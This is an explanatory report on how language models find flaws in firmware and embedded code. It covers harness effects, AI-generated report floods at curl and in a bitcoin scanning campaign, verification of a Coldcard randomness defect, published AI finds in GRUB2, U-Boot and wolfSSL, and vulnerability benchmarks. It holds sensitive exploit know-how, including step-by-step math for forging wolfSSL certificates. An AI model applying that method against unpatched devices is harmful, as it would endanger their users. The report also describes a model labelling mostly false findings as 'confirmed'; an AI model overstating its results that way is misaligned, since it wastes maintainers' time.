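Detailed prompts can also distract the model. When Kilo told GLM-5.2 to review the code as if deciding whether to block or approve a release, the model looked for weak password hashing and missing rate limits, and found fewer of the planted bugs than with milder wording. Rewording the prompt affected the results more than changing how long the model reasoned.

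Dividing a review into several prompts produces more findings, though not necessarily more high-severity ones. Nohl split one set of instructions for reviewing a financial web application into separate steps. Claude Opus 4.6 then reported 43 findings instead of 22, and GLM-5 reported 54 instead of 28. But the number that the models rated high or critical rose only from 9 to 11 for Claude and fell from 11 to 10 for GLM-5. The counts include false positives.

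Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three general coding harnesses and found that switching harness changed about as many results as running the same one again. Where they could put a limit on the difference, it was 2 to 5 percentage points. However, one harness was 14 points ahead with one model and 8 to 9 points behind with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, but token use differed 40-fold.

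The effects are larger in security reviews. Pedhapati and colleagues, whose company Hacktron sells such reviews, tested models on 15 patched bugs in a web application. GPT-5.5 found 11 with Hacktron's system and seven in Codex. The gap is wider in Hacktron's headline scores, 89% and 49%, because they give more weight to serious bugs. Opus 4.8 gained much less, finding six bugs with Hacktron's system and five in Claude Code. In the wolfSSL comparison, two harnesses running Opus 4.8 found 15 and 3 of 64 known flaws. IBM's own system found 33 with the much cheaper gpt-5-mini, although it produced more reports than the others.

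A likely explanation is that a coding task usually specifies what to fix, while in an open search the agent has to choose where to look. Hacktron's and IBM's systems narrow that choice by assigning the model specific tasks or places in the code. A firmware team would therefore probably gain more from a good list of secrets, properties and boundaries than from switching between general coding agents.

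The models may be a small part of the total cost. Galea Curmi and Wilde's combinations cost between $0.01 and $2.90 for each confirmed flaw, but those figures exclude the independent review that confirmed the flaws.

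## Checking what a model reports

Models can now produce reports much faster than people can check them. In early August 2026, days after the Coldcard thefts, volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team began scanning bitcoin's open-source software with several models. Bitcoin Magazine reported 4,962 findings after 27.5 hours. *Bitcoin Red Team Update*, by the campaign's pseudonymous coordinator, calle, reported 7,958 after 108 hours. By then, 25 developers had spent a little over $58,000 on AI, or about $7 per finding.

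| | After 27.5 hours | After 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 390 | 501 |
| Findings | 4,962 | 7,958 |
| Rated high or critical | 720 (14.5%) | 1,280 (about 16%) |
| With a reproducible proof of concept | No figure | About 1,970 (24.7%) |
| Passed on to the projects | No figure | About 2,340 (29.4%) |

The update presents the growing shares of severe findings and of findings with a proof of concept as signs of better accuracy. A proof of concept is some evidence, because another person can run it. The severity ratings are much weaker evidence, because a model that overstates severity would also raise the share of severe findings.

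Neither share shows how many findings were real. calle published no false-positive rate and no count of findings that maintainers had confirmed. Maintainers couldn't have confirmed most of the findings yet, because the team had sent them fewer than a third.

At least one finding was serious. *The End of Long Embargoes*, a newsletter article (inbitcoinwetrust, 2026), reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the payment software BTCPay Server within days of the team's private report. Unchained reported that the coordinator apologised to overwhelmed maintainers and said the team was still learning to separate real findings from noise, but argued that it had to move fast because others could find the same flaws.

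### What curl's maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data, have kept an unusually good public record of such reports. curl runs in cars, televisions and many other devices, so its flaws can end up in firmware. Its lead developer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that the project received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025. About 5% described genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop", or machine-written junk.

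By April 2026, almost every report to curl involved AI, and most were of high quality. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. But the number of reports had also grown, to more than one a day in May, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026). If 15% are confirmed, seven reports a week would include about one vulnerability and leave the maintainers about six to reject, compared with about two a week in early 2025. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, a break that Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes as a great relief.

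In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model, used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project a report of five vulnerabilities that the model had labeled "confirmed". curl's security team spent hours checking them and agreed with one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

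The model had rechecked each finding against the source code before reporting it. That wasn't enough, because the code alone doesn't show which limitations the developers have accepted and documented. A firmware team should therefore give the checking agent the documentation too. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

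A false-positive rate depends on what counts as a false positive. Suppose a tool reports 50 vulnerabilities, of which five are real, 40 are ordinary bugs and five are not defects at all. The rate is 10% if only the non-defects count as false positives, and 90% if the ordinary bugs count too. Anyone comparing two tools needs to know which definition each maker used.

### How many reports are real

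The share of real reports depends on the number of real defects D, the detection rate d and the number of false positives F:

share of reports that are real = Dd / (Dd + F)

Suppose a firmware project contains five serious defects. A model has a 20% chance of detecting each one and also makes 84 false reports. On average, it produces 85 reports, one of which is real.

Stenberg's account of curl gives a realistic basis for estimating how long it takes to check a report. Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. If three people spend an hour each, checking a report takes three working hours.

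| Review | Real reports | False reports | Share real | Hours of checking | Hours per real defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 84 | 1.2% | 255 | 255 |
| Detection rate doubled to 40% | 2 | 84 | 2.3% | 258 | 129 |
| Second model filters the reports | 0.9 | 8.4 | 9.7% | 28 | 31 |

The filter in the last row removes 90% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones. The models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests lost about the same share of real findings when they rechecked their own reports. The filter saves more than 200 hours of checking, but it doesn't help find the four defects that the model never reported. Based on Stenberg's range, checking all 85 reports would take between 128 and 1,020 hours.

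A team with only 30 hours can check ten of the 85 findings. If it picks them at random, it has a 12% chance of including the real defect. The chance that the model reports any particular defect and the team then checks it is only about 2.4%.

Sorting the reports by severity helps only if the model rates the real defect correctly. A report of the Coldcard defect might have said that a guard in `random.c` checks whether a setting exists, not what its value is. That would be correct and important, but it sounds like a minor cleanup, and an engineer who has just rejected forty reports could easily skip it. A list that long is plausible, since the AI-assisted Coldcard review that missed the defect had 85 findings. It is safer to start with reports about code that creates or protects secrets, whatever their rating.

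### Why a silent substitution is hard to confirm

A memory error is fairly easy to confirm. An engineer runs the program on the input the model supplied, using a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, and the program stops at a specific line. Another engineer who doubts the report can repeat the test.

A device that uses the wrong random source still works normally, creating a valid wallet, receiving bitcoin and restoring its backups. An engineer checking a model's report of this bug can't tell which source the 32 bytes came from by looking at them.

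The obvious proof of concept for the Coldcard bug would recreate a stranger's wallet seed. That requires the right chip identifier, timer readings and number of earlier random draws, plus a search through the remaining possibilities. Block published its analysis without a proof of concept, and its explanation of the cause was correct. A team that rejects every report without one will therefore tend to keep reports of crashes and discard findings like this.

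### Checking the build and the device

An engineer can settle this by checking which function the program uses. These commands find the address of `rng_get()` in the finished program and translate it into a source file and line, if the build kept its debugging information.

```sh
arm-none-eabi-nm firmware.elf | grep ' rng_get$'
arm-none-eabi-addr2line -f -e firmware.elf <address>
```

For the affected Coldcard firmware, the second command should point to MicroPython's `rng.c`, and the line number would show that the compiler kept the software version.

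This check covers only the build on the engineer's computer, and the program on customers' devices might be different. Coinkite says an outside developer called PortlandHODL addressed this for version 5.6.0 by rebuilding the firmware and matching every byte of code and data in the signed release.

Coinkite's first fix makes the build fail when the wrong file supplies the function, which repeats the check for every release. The start-up check that Coinkite added in August tests the connection on the device itself, and the device stops if the test fails. A simple way to write such a check is to have the driver count its reads, call `rng_get()` once and see whether the count has gone up.

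None of these checks would detect a developer switching the wallet code to another random function, but counting the hardware reads while a real device creates a seed would. Shiny's test of a repaired Mk4 counted these reads and found the expected eight 32-bit reads. A debugger can count them by pausing the processor whenever it reads the circuit's data register. Finished security devices usually have a locked debug port, so a team would normally need a development board.

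Even if the firmware makes the right number of reads, the seed may not use all the data. On the later Coldcard models, the old firmware fetched 40 bytes from the secure elements but kept only four, so someone who counted the bytes fetched would not have noticed the loss.

Owners can check some of the later steps. The current firmware can display the 256 bits that the device generated before it mixed in the owner's dice rolls or coin flips. Coinkite explains how to repeat the mixing on another computer with a public script. If the results match, the device mixed the values correctly, but the owner still can't tell whether the 256 bits came from the noise circuit.

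### Why randomness tests can't settle it

Statistical tests on those bits wouldn't help. The SHA-256 hashes of 1, 2, 3 and so on pass every practical test, even though anyone can reproduce them.

The documentation for *verify coldcard dice seed*, an older tool for checking seeds made with dice, warns of a counterfeit wallet that uses only 30 bits of entropy and calculates the rest of each seed. These seeds would probably pass every randomness test, but a thief would have only about a billion wallets to watch.

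Restarting the device many times is more informative than collecting a long output from one start, because a small set of starting states eventually repeats. With N equally likely states and n restarts, the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2N

If the clock registers on an older Coldcard don't advance after a cold start, as Block suspects, the device has at most 80,000 starting states. About six pairs of restarts out of 1,000 restarts should then produce identical output, assuming the device draws the same number of random values before each sample. A working hardware generator would produce no matches.

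If all the timers vary independently, there are about 1.8 trillion states. The tester would need about 1.6 million restarts for an even chance of one match, which would take three years at one restart a minute. The later models reseed, which makes a match even less likely. So although a match would prove that something is wrong, the tester can conclude very little from finding none.

### What the standards cover

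NIST's SP 800-90B is the main American standard for entropy sources. Kelsey's *Health tests in 90B* describes an entropy source as a noise source, health tests that check whether the noise source still works, and optional processing of the noise source's output. The health tests run at start-up, continuously and on request. They are necessary because noise sources are fragile. Ring oscillators, for example, can lock together and stop varying independently.

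NIST recommends two continuous tests, which bunniestudios' *Monitoring the Health of Precursor’s TRNGs* applies to a handheld device. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

H is the entropy the designer claims for each sample, and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With one bit per sample and a false-alarm chance of 2⁻²⁰, C is 21. The adaptive proportion test raises an alarm when one value appears too often within a fixed number of samples. Both tests are good at detecting a stuck or badly biased circuit, but the Coldcard's software generator would pass them.

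To validate a source, a laboratory reviews its design and analyses a million raw samples from one continuous run. It then analyses another million, 1,000 from each of 1,000 restarts, according to *Cryptographic Testing*, a page by atsec, a company that performs these assessments.

The German standard AIS-31 has a similar role in security certification in Europe. It requires a physical generator to have a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the noise arises and how much entropy it provides. The generator must also detect a total failure of the noise source and a decline in its quality. Some hardware follows both standards, including the entropy block in the open-source chip design OpenTitan. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, that block is off after power-up until software enables it, so even a block that meets both standards is useful only if the firmware switches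 it on and uses its output.

### Would the standards have caught the defect?

An SP 800-90B assessment of the Coldcard's noise circuit would probably have missed the defect, because the circuit worked. That standard, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez Turan, Barker and colleagues), covers the entropy source itself. Its companion SP 800-90A covers deterministic generators, and SP 800-90C covers how to combine them with an entropy source. An AIS-31 assessment limited to the circuit would have the same gap.

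The outcome might have been different if the laboratory had mistakenly taken its raw samples from the `rng_get()` that the wallet used. The million samples from one run would probably have looked fine. But if an older device had only 80,000 starting states, the 1,000 restarts would almost certainly have included at least one identical pair. One of the standard's calculations detects long repeated passages, and a single repeated run of 1,000 samples would reduce its entropy estimate to almost zero, so the device would have failed. An older device whose timers varied freely, or a later model, would probably have passed.

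An evaluator applying SP 800-90A and SP 800-90C would have had a clear reason to reject the design, because Yasmarang isn't an approved generator. But the evaluator would first have had to discover that the wallet used Yasmarang, and Coinkite's reviewers had missed that.

The security executive Nick Percoco has argued for end-to-end verification, and this defect strongly supports his case. For a wallet, that would mean testing the whole path from the noise circuit to the finished seed. On a development board or in an emulator, a tester can replace the circuit's output with known values and create a wallet, then change one of those values and create the wallet again, keeping the timers and all other inputs constant. In the affected Coldcard firmware, the seed would have stayed the same.

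In correct firmware, changing any of the eight 32-bit values should change the seed, and an independent program should be able to calculate the new seed. Testing this would also expose firmware that reads all eight values but discards most of them. The test can't show that the real circuit is unpredictable, so a team still needs the kind of assessment that SP 800-90B and AIS-31 describe.

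## What models have found in real firmware and embedded code

Since 2025, people using language models have found dozens of embedded software flaws that now have a public record or a fix. Most are memory errors in code that reads untrusted data, and only a few resemble the Coldcard defect.

### Bootloaders

A bootloader is the program that starts a device and loads its operating system. In 2025, Microsoft described 20 vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders. Eleven were in GRUB2, which commonly starts Linux computers. Four were in U-Boot and five in Barebox, which are both common in embedded devices. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, the standard public identifier, and the maintainers released fixes in February 2025.

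The team used Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security work, alongside CodeQL, fuzzing and manual review. Copilot listed networking, filesystems and cryptographic signatures as the most likely places for flaws. The team chose filesystems, partly because it was already studying the network code, then asked Copilot for the five most pressing problems in the code for the JFFS2 filesystem. Three were false positives, one was not exploitable, and one was an integer overflow worth investigating.

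The code for another filesystem, JFS, had a flaw of the same kind. In simplified form:

```c
uint64_t size = length_from_disk_image();
char *symlink = grub_malloc(size + 1);
read_file(symlink, size);
```

An attacker who supplies the disk image can set `size` to the largest 64-bit number. Adding one then gives zero, so the program allocates an empty buffer, and the last line writes past its end.

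GRUB2's developers already had functions that add and multiply safely but hadn't used them everywhere. Copilot helped Microsoft's team look for the same mistake in other files and then for similar code on GitHub. That search led to U-Boot and Barebox, which share code with GRUB2. Microsoft estimates that Copilot saved about a week of manual review.

Microsoft doesn't say which of the 20 flaws were found with Copilot and which with other methods. This matters most for the one configuration defect among them. GRUB2's production builds disable commands that read memory, such as `read_byte`, but the developers had left `dump`, which also reads memory, enabled. A reviewer could find this by listing every command that reads memory and checking whether the production build disables it, but there is no evidence that a model did.

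In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found another memory error in U-Boot, this time in the code that loads programs in EFI, a format from PC firmware. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot*, each file contained a list of addresses for U-Boot to adjust, and U-Boot didn't check that they were inside the file's buffer. A malicious file could make U-Boot write about 20 MB past the buffer and could take control of the device before its operating system started.

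The evidence was a crash log from a small test program that called the loader with AddressSanitizer enabled, so the demonstration didn't need a device. The security firm Calif confirmed the flaw and handled the report, which reached U-Boot's maintainers on 8 May. They replied the next day and released a patch on 6 June. Microsoft's four earlier finds in U-Boot were all in filesystem code, so they gave no reason to think the rest of U-Boot was safe.

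### An embedded encryption library

Models have found a wider range of flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library for embedded devices. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 12 wolfSSL findings with public CVE numbers. Five were memory errors, and seven were mistakes in the cryptography, mostly missing or incomplete checks.

wolfSSL's maintainer rated one of them critical. An attacker could forge a certificate for any server, and devices that relied on wolfSSL would accept it, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. To check a signature, wolfSSL hashes the certificate and then runs a verification routine. It chose the hashing step from a field in the certificate, which the attacker controls, and the verification routine from the type of the certificate authority's key. It never checked that the two belonged to the same algorithm.

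The attacker could therefore name Ed25519 in a certificate that claimed to come from an authority using ECDSA. Ed25519 needs no separate hashing step, so that step did nothing, and the ECDSA routine, which needs a hash, treated the empty one as zero.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The verifier accepts it if

x(e·s⁻¹·G + r·s⁻¹·Q) = r

Here e is the hash, G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, Q is the authority's public key, and x() takes a point's horizontal coordinate. If e is zero, the first term disappears:

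x(r·s⁻¹·Q) = r

The attacker picks any number k and sets r = x(k·Q) and s = r·k⁻¹. Then r·s⁻¹ equals k, and the equation holds. The attacker does not need the authority's private key, and the same signature works for any certificate because the calculation no longer uses the certificate's contents.

The wolfSSL bug is the published find closest to the Coldcard defect. Skipping the hash is correct for Ed25519, and the ECDSA routine works when it receives a proper hash, but wolfSSL connected the two incorrectly. Unlike the incorrect connection in the Coldcard, this one occurs at runtime and depends on the attacker's input, so a forged certificate is enough to prove the bug.

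A device maker still needs the build configuration to know whether its product was vulnerable. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the flaw affects ECDSA checks only in builds that also enable EdDSA (which includes Ed25519) or the newer algorithm ML-DSA. It affects versions from 3.12.0 until 5.9.1, which fixed it. Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and the patch came out on 8 April.

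Anthropic credits the discovery to Claude without naming a version, but the CVE record lists Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as the finder. Neither source describes how Claude and Carlini divided the work. Anthropic's general policy is to have a human researcher review and confirm a finding before reporting it.

Mythos Preview found several other flaws in wolfSSL. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a signature check that accepted a signature in which both numbers were zero. Another flaw was in how wolfSSL checked authentication tags, short codes that show whether someone has altered a message. It took the tag's length from the message itself and accepted tags as short as one byte, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl*. An attacker has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing a one-byte tag.

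The model also found that wolfSSL reused nonces when encrypting with the ARIA cipher. Models can find this kind of flaw, but with difficulty, since every set-up in *The History Is the Detector* missed one. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the model found the flaw by static analysis, and nobody had yet reproduced it in a running program. The maintainer still accepted it and rated it medium, so maintainers can accept a silent flaw without a crash as proof.

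It is harder to tell what models have found in real-time operating systems, the small systems that run time-critical devices. The Zephyr Project, which makes one, describes several memory errors from 2026. One of these errors let a program copy a 128-byte address into a 24-byte buffer. The project's description doesn't credit a model, but the finder may have used one without saying so.

### What a reviewer needed to see

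The table sorts the best-documented finds by the information a reviewer needs, on the same scale as the earlier table of embedded defects.

| Find | Information needed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| GRUB2, overflow in JFS code | One function | Possibly Security Copilot |
| wolfSSL, signature of two zeros | One function and the algorithm's rules | Mythos Preview |
| U-Boot, write past the EFI buffer | The loader and the file format | Mythos Preview |
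| wolfSSL, one-byte tags | The message decoder and the decryption function | Mythos Preview |
| wolfSSL, forged certificates | Several functions in two files, plus the build settings to tell which products are affected | Claude, version not named |
| GRUB2, `dump` left enabled | The commands available in production builds | Unclear |

None of these finds required a running device or the linker's output. The forged-certificate flaw is the best evidence that a model can notice when two individually correct pieces of code don't work together. But both pieces were in the same library, while the code involved in the Coldcard bug was spread across three repositories and two programming languages.

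### When only the binary exists

A buyer or outside researcher often has only the firmware image, the file that the maker distributes as an update. On a router or camera that runs Linux, the image usually contains a bootloader, the core of the operating system and a compressed filesystem. An extraction tool finds these parts by their opening bytes and unpacks the filesystem into folders of programs, scripts and settings. The image for a small device like the Coldcard is just a block of machine code, and the reviewer has to work out where in memory it belongs. If the maker has encrypted the image, the reviewer can't start without the key.

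The next step is to decompile the programs, which means turning machine code back into approximate C. A decompiler might show the toy product's key-making code like this:

```c
uint FUN_08004a1c(void) { return FUN_0800613e(); }

uint FUN_0800613e(void) {
    DAT_20000410 = DAT_20000410 * 0x19660d + 0x3c6ef35f;
    return DAT_20000410;
}
```

The names `make_key()` and `get_random()` are gone, along with the comments and the setting, but the code still shows what the device does. The second function multiplies and adds, so it computes its output from a formula. A hardware driver would instead read from an address that the chip's manual assigns to the noise circuit.

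A misrouted call is easier to find in the binary than in the source, because the preprocessor and linker have already determined which function is called, and no submodule can be left out of the review. But it is harder for a model to recognize that this function generates keys, because the binary lacks the names and comments that show what the programmers intended.

A reviewer may also be able to run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. The emulator has to imitate the device's other circuits too, or the firmware may stop while waiting for one of them. It can then record whether the firmware reads the noise circuit while making a key.

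### A tree of agents on router firmware

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* described how agents tended to guess when asked outright to find flaws in firmware images. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this with FirmHive, a harness that uses a general model with tools and no hand-written rules for particular flaws.

FirmHive starts with one agent that receives the unpacked firmware and a request. That agent can hand a folder or file to a new agent, which can create more agents, down to ones that trace data through a single function. Each new agent starts with an empty context and returns its result to the agent that created it, so no agent has to keep the whole search in its context. Agents that study files also share a store of findings, which lets them connect a weakness in one program with a setting in another. They can run shell commands and the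 decompiling tool radare2, but they don't run the firmware.

The researchers tested 49 images from NETGEAR, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda, with about 64,000 files in total. The hardest task was to find paths by which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. They gave the same task and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to three other set-ups. These are averages per image:

| Set-up | Reports | Reasoning steps | Files opened | Tokens |
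|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.1 | 47 | 5 | 0.2 million |
| Fixed pipeline of agents | 1.4 | 290 | 121 | 2.4 million |
| Agents under one coordinator | 2.1 | 430 | 19 | 2.1 million |
| FirmHive | 36.8 | 5,007 | 80 | 17.4 million |

The fixed pipeline opened more files than FirmHive but reported very little, so opening files was not enough. FirmHive's agents spent far more steps on the files they opened. FirmHive's advantage may come partly from using more tokens. The single agent could have run about 80 times with the same number of tokens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

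FirmHive produced 1,802 reports. The researchers call them vulnerabilities in the study's abstract, but they checked only a sample. Of 200 reports that FirmHive had classified as real, they judged 142 to be exploitable and 42 to be false, and they don't account for the other 16. If that 71% precision held across all the reports, roughly 1,280 would be exploitable. The researchers counted a flaw as exploitable if an attacker who was already connected and logged in could use it. They report no confirmations from the manufacturers.

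FirmHive also threw away real flaws. Of 100 reports that it had rejected as false, 26 turned out to be real.

Two conventional firmware analysers, Mango and SaTC, were run on the same images. Mango made 1,109 reports and SaTC made 644. Mango's precision was 48%, so FirmHive probably found more than twice as many real flaws as Mango. But Mango checks only for buffer overflows and for input that reaches a command or other dangerous operation in compiled programs. For those kinds of flaw, FirmHive made 1,206 reports, only 9% more than Mango. Most of FirmHive's lead came from flaws that Mango doesn't check for, such as login bypasses in the device's web pages.

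The results were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the hardest task, about 76% of the distinct reports from two runs appeared in both. Changing the model also made little difference. On ten images, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 312 and 385 reports, with a precision of 69% to 73%. All four models are old, and newer ones may differ more.

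FirmHive's main task wouldn't cover the Coldcard defect, because no untrusted input reaches the wallet seed. A team could instead ask it to "trace every key to its source of randomness". FirmHive would probably suit that job well, since it can follow one path across many files, but nobody has published such a test.

### Classifiers trained on firmware

Security Copilot, Mythos Preview and the models in FirmHive are general language models. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at security work. Another approach is to train a smaller model only to label code as vulnerable or not.

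Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, tested whether such classifiers still work on firmware when trained on other software. They collected source code from firmware projects on GitHub, and three experts checked the labels. The researchers set part of this code aside for testing and removed training examples that overlapped with it.

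They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses the numbers of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On MCC, a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. When most code is safe, a classifier that labels everything safe gets high accuracy but not a high MCC.

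| Detector | MCC on firmware code |
|---|---|
| Trained on PrimeVul (general software) | 0.44 |
| Trained on firmware code | 0.58 |
| Trained on general software, then on firmware code | 0.69 |
| Five classifiers of the previous kind, combined | 0.73 |
| Conventional static analyser | 0.31 |
| General language model with a few examples | 0.27 |

Classifiers trained on general software were much less useful on firmware. The study is less informative about firmware unlike anything in the training set, because the best classifiers were trained on the same collection used to test them. A check on vulnerabilities published after the training data ended gave an encouraging 0.65.

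The general model's low score is weak evidence about how well agents would perform. The model was given only a few examples, while the classifiers had specialised training. Rumman and colleagues also don't name the model or state how many code samples they used.

Even the best classifier would produce many false alarms on a whole product. When set to wrongly flag 0.5% of safe code, it missed 21% of the vulnerabilities. In firmware with 10,000 functions, five of them vulnerable, it would flag about four vulnerable functions and 50 safe ones.

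When the researchers renamed the variables and functions, the combined classifiers' score fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The classifiers evidently relied partly on names, which decompiled firmware often lacks.

### What the published finds can show

The bootloader and wolfSSL finds add up to 33 flaws.

| Kind of defect | Microsoft's bootloader work | wolfSSL | U-Boot, 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
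| Memory error | 18 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Cryptographic error | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Configuration defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Call to the wrong function through the build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone could reasonably count the forged-certificate flaw as an integration defect instead of a cryptographic error, which would raise the number of integration or configuration defects to two out of 33. Anthropic's list also includes two flaws in dnsmasq, a network program found in many routers, and one in open62541, a library for industrial equipment. All three are memory or input-handling errors.

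These numbers depend partly on how Microsoft and Anthropic searched, so they don't show that models are 24 times better at finding memory errors than configuration defects. Microsoft searched filesystem code, which reads untrusted data, and Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool could confirm them. Both also searched shared open-source components. A defect like the Coldcard's arises when a manufacturer combines such components into a product, so a search of the components alone would seldom find one.

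Suppose a group of libraries contains 100 memory errors and one misrouted call, and a model has a 50% chance of finding each. Its published list would contain about 50 memory errors and, half the time, no misrouted call. A model that could never find misrouted calls might produce the same list.

Some kinds of flaw are also more likely than others to reach the public. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those. Anthropic gives priority to flaws rated critical or high. A defect like the Coldcard's could sound minor in a report, get a low rating and wait a long time for review.

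A confirmed finding isn't always new or useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The security company VulnCheck found 18 published findings that the maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends, so the public list leaves out many recent finds.

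The largest gap in the evidence concerns the models' failures. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has published a list of the flaws that its models missed in the same code, and companies have little reason to announce a review that found nothing. Coinkite's admission that its AI reviews missed the Coldcard defect is unusual, and it came only after thieves had found the defect.

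## What vulnerability benchmarks measure and how far they apply to firmware

The flaws in a benchmark are known in advance, so researchers can count the ones a model misses. Microsoft's and Anthropic's lists of finds don't include that count. The best models now score above 80% on several benchmarks, but nearly all the flaws in those tests are memory errors that crash a program, unlike the Coldcard flaw, which caused no crash.

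### How a benchmark works

Building a vulnerability benchmark means choosing the code, the information and tools the model gets, what counts as proof of success, and the number of attempts. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes choices that several later benchmarks share.

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. For each flaw, the researchers searched the project's history for the change that fixed it and kept copies of the program from just before and just after that change. Half of the tasks involve more than 387,000 lines of code.

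In the main task, the model receives the old source code, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can see how the program responds to each attempt and try again. It succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

In one task, the description included the function name `ReadMNGImage()` and the condition that a certain part of an image file had to be shorter than five bytes. GPT-4.1 searched for the function, read it and found a sample image to copy. Its first malformed image had no effect. It then added a zero byte, and the program crashed.

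The description helps a lot. GPT-4.1 solved about 9.4% of the tasks with it and 3.5% without it.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. That is well below the roughly 96% expected if every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

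### What current models score

The table shows how fast scores have risen on three benchmarks, and how much the information given to the model differs between them.

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model receives besides the code | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | A description of the flaw | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4, 2025) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | The location, the type of flaw and the expected error | 58.4% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 85.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
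| CyberGym-E2E, intended flaw | 920 | Nothing about the flaw | 7.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, first 615 tasks) | 22.2% (GPT-5.4) |

The later CyberGym score comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, a difference too small to mean much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls CyberGym essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

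#### SEC-bench and SEC-bench Pro

The original *SEC-bench* (2025) contained 200 real flaws, and the best coding agent produced a working demonstration for only 18% of them. Its harder successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), contains 207 flaws from the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and 137 from the Linux kernel. The agent has 90 minutes to audit the named source files and write a program that triggers the flaw, and it may not use fuzzing.

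GPT-5.5 solved 77% of the Linux tasks but less than half of the browser tasks. Lee and colleagues think this is because a program can call the kernel directly, whereas a browser flaw may appear only after the engine has optimised the code in a particular way. Open-weight models did much worse. GLM-5 solved 13 of the 344 tasks. Kimi K2.5 solved two of the 103 Chrome tasks, and Kimi K2.6 later solved 12, according to SEC-bench's results page.

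How a benchmark defines success can considerably change its scores. Lee and colleagues tested a strict version of CyberGym's rule that required the fixed program to finish cleanly. It rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, some because the fixed program ended with a harmless error code. Their own method also runs each solution on the latest version of the software, then uses a language model to judge whether the crash came from the intended flaw.

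#### Searching without a hint

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to open search. The agent gets the project and its build tools, with up to 90 minutes and $10 per task. It has to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a fix that passes the project's tests. The researchers then check whether the fix also stops the crash caused by the flaw they intended the agent to find.

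GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of the tasks and produced a valid fix in 65.9%, but its fix covered the intended flaw in only 22.2%. In the other successful runs, it found and fixed something else.

Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two benchmarks give the clearest evidence of how much a hint helps. It scored 74% on CyberGym, which provides a description of the flaw. On CyberGym-E2E, which doesn't, it fixed the intended flaw in 26.2% of the tasks, even with no cost limit. The description doesn't account for the whole gap, because the tasks differ and CyberGym-E2E also requires a fix. The CyberGym-E2E score might also be higher if the agents had to keep searching after their first success.

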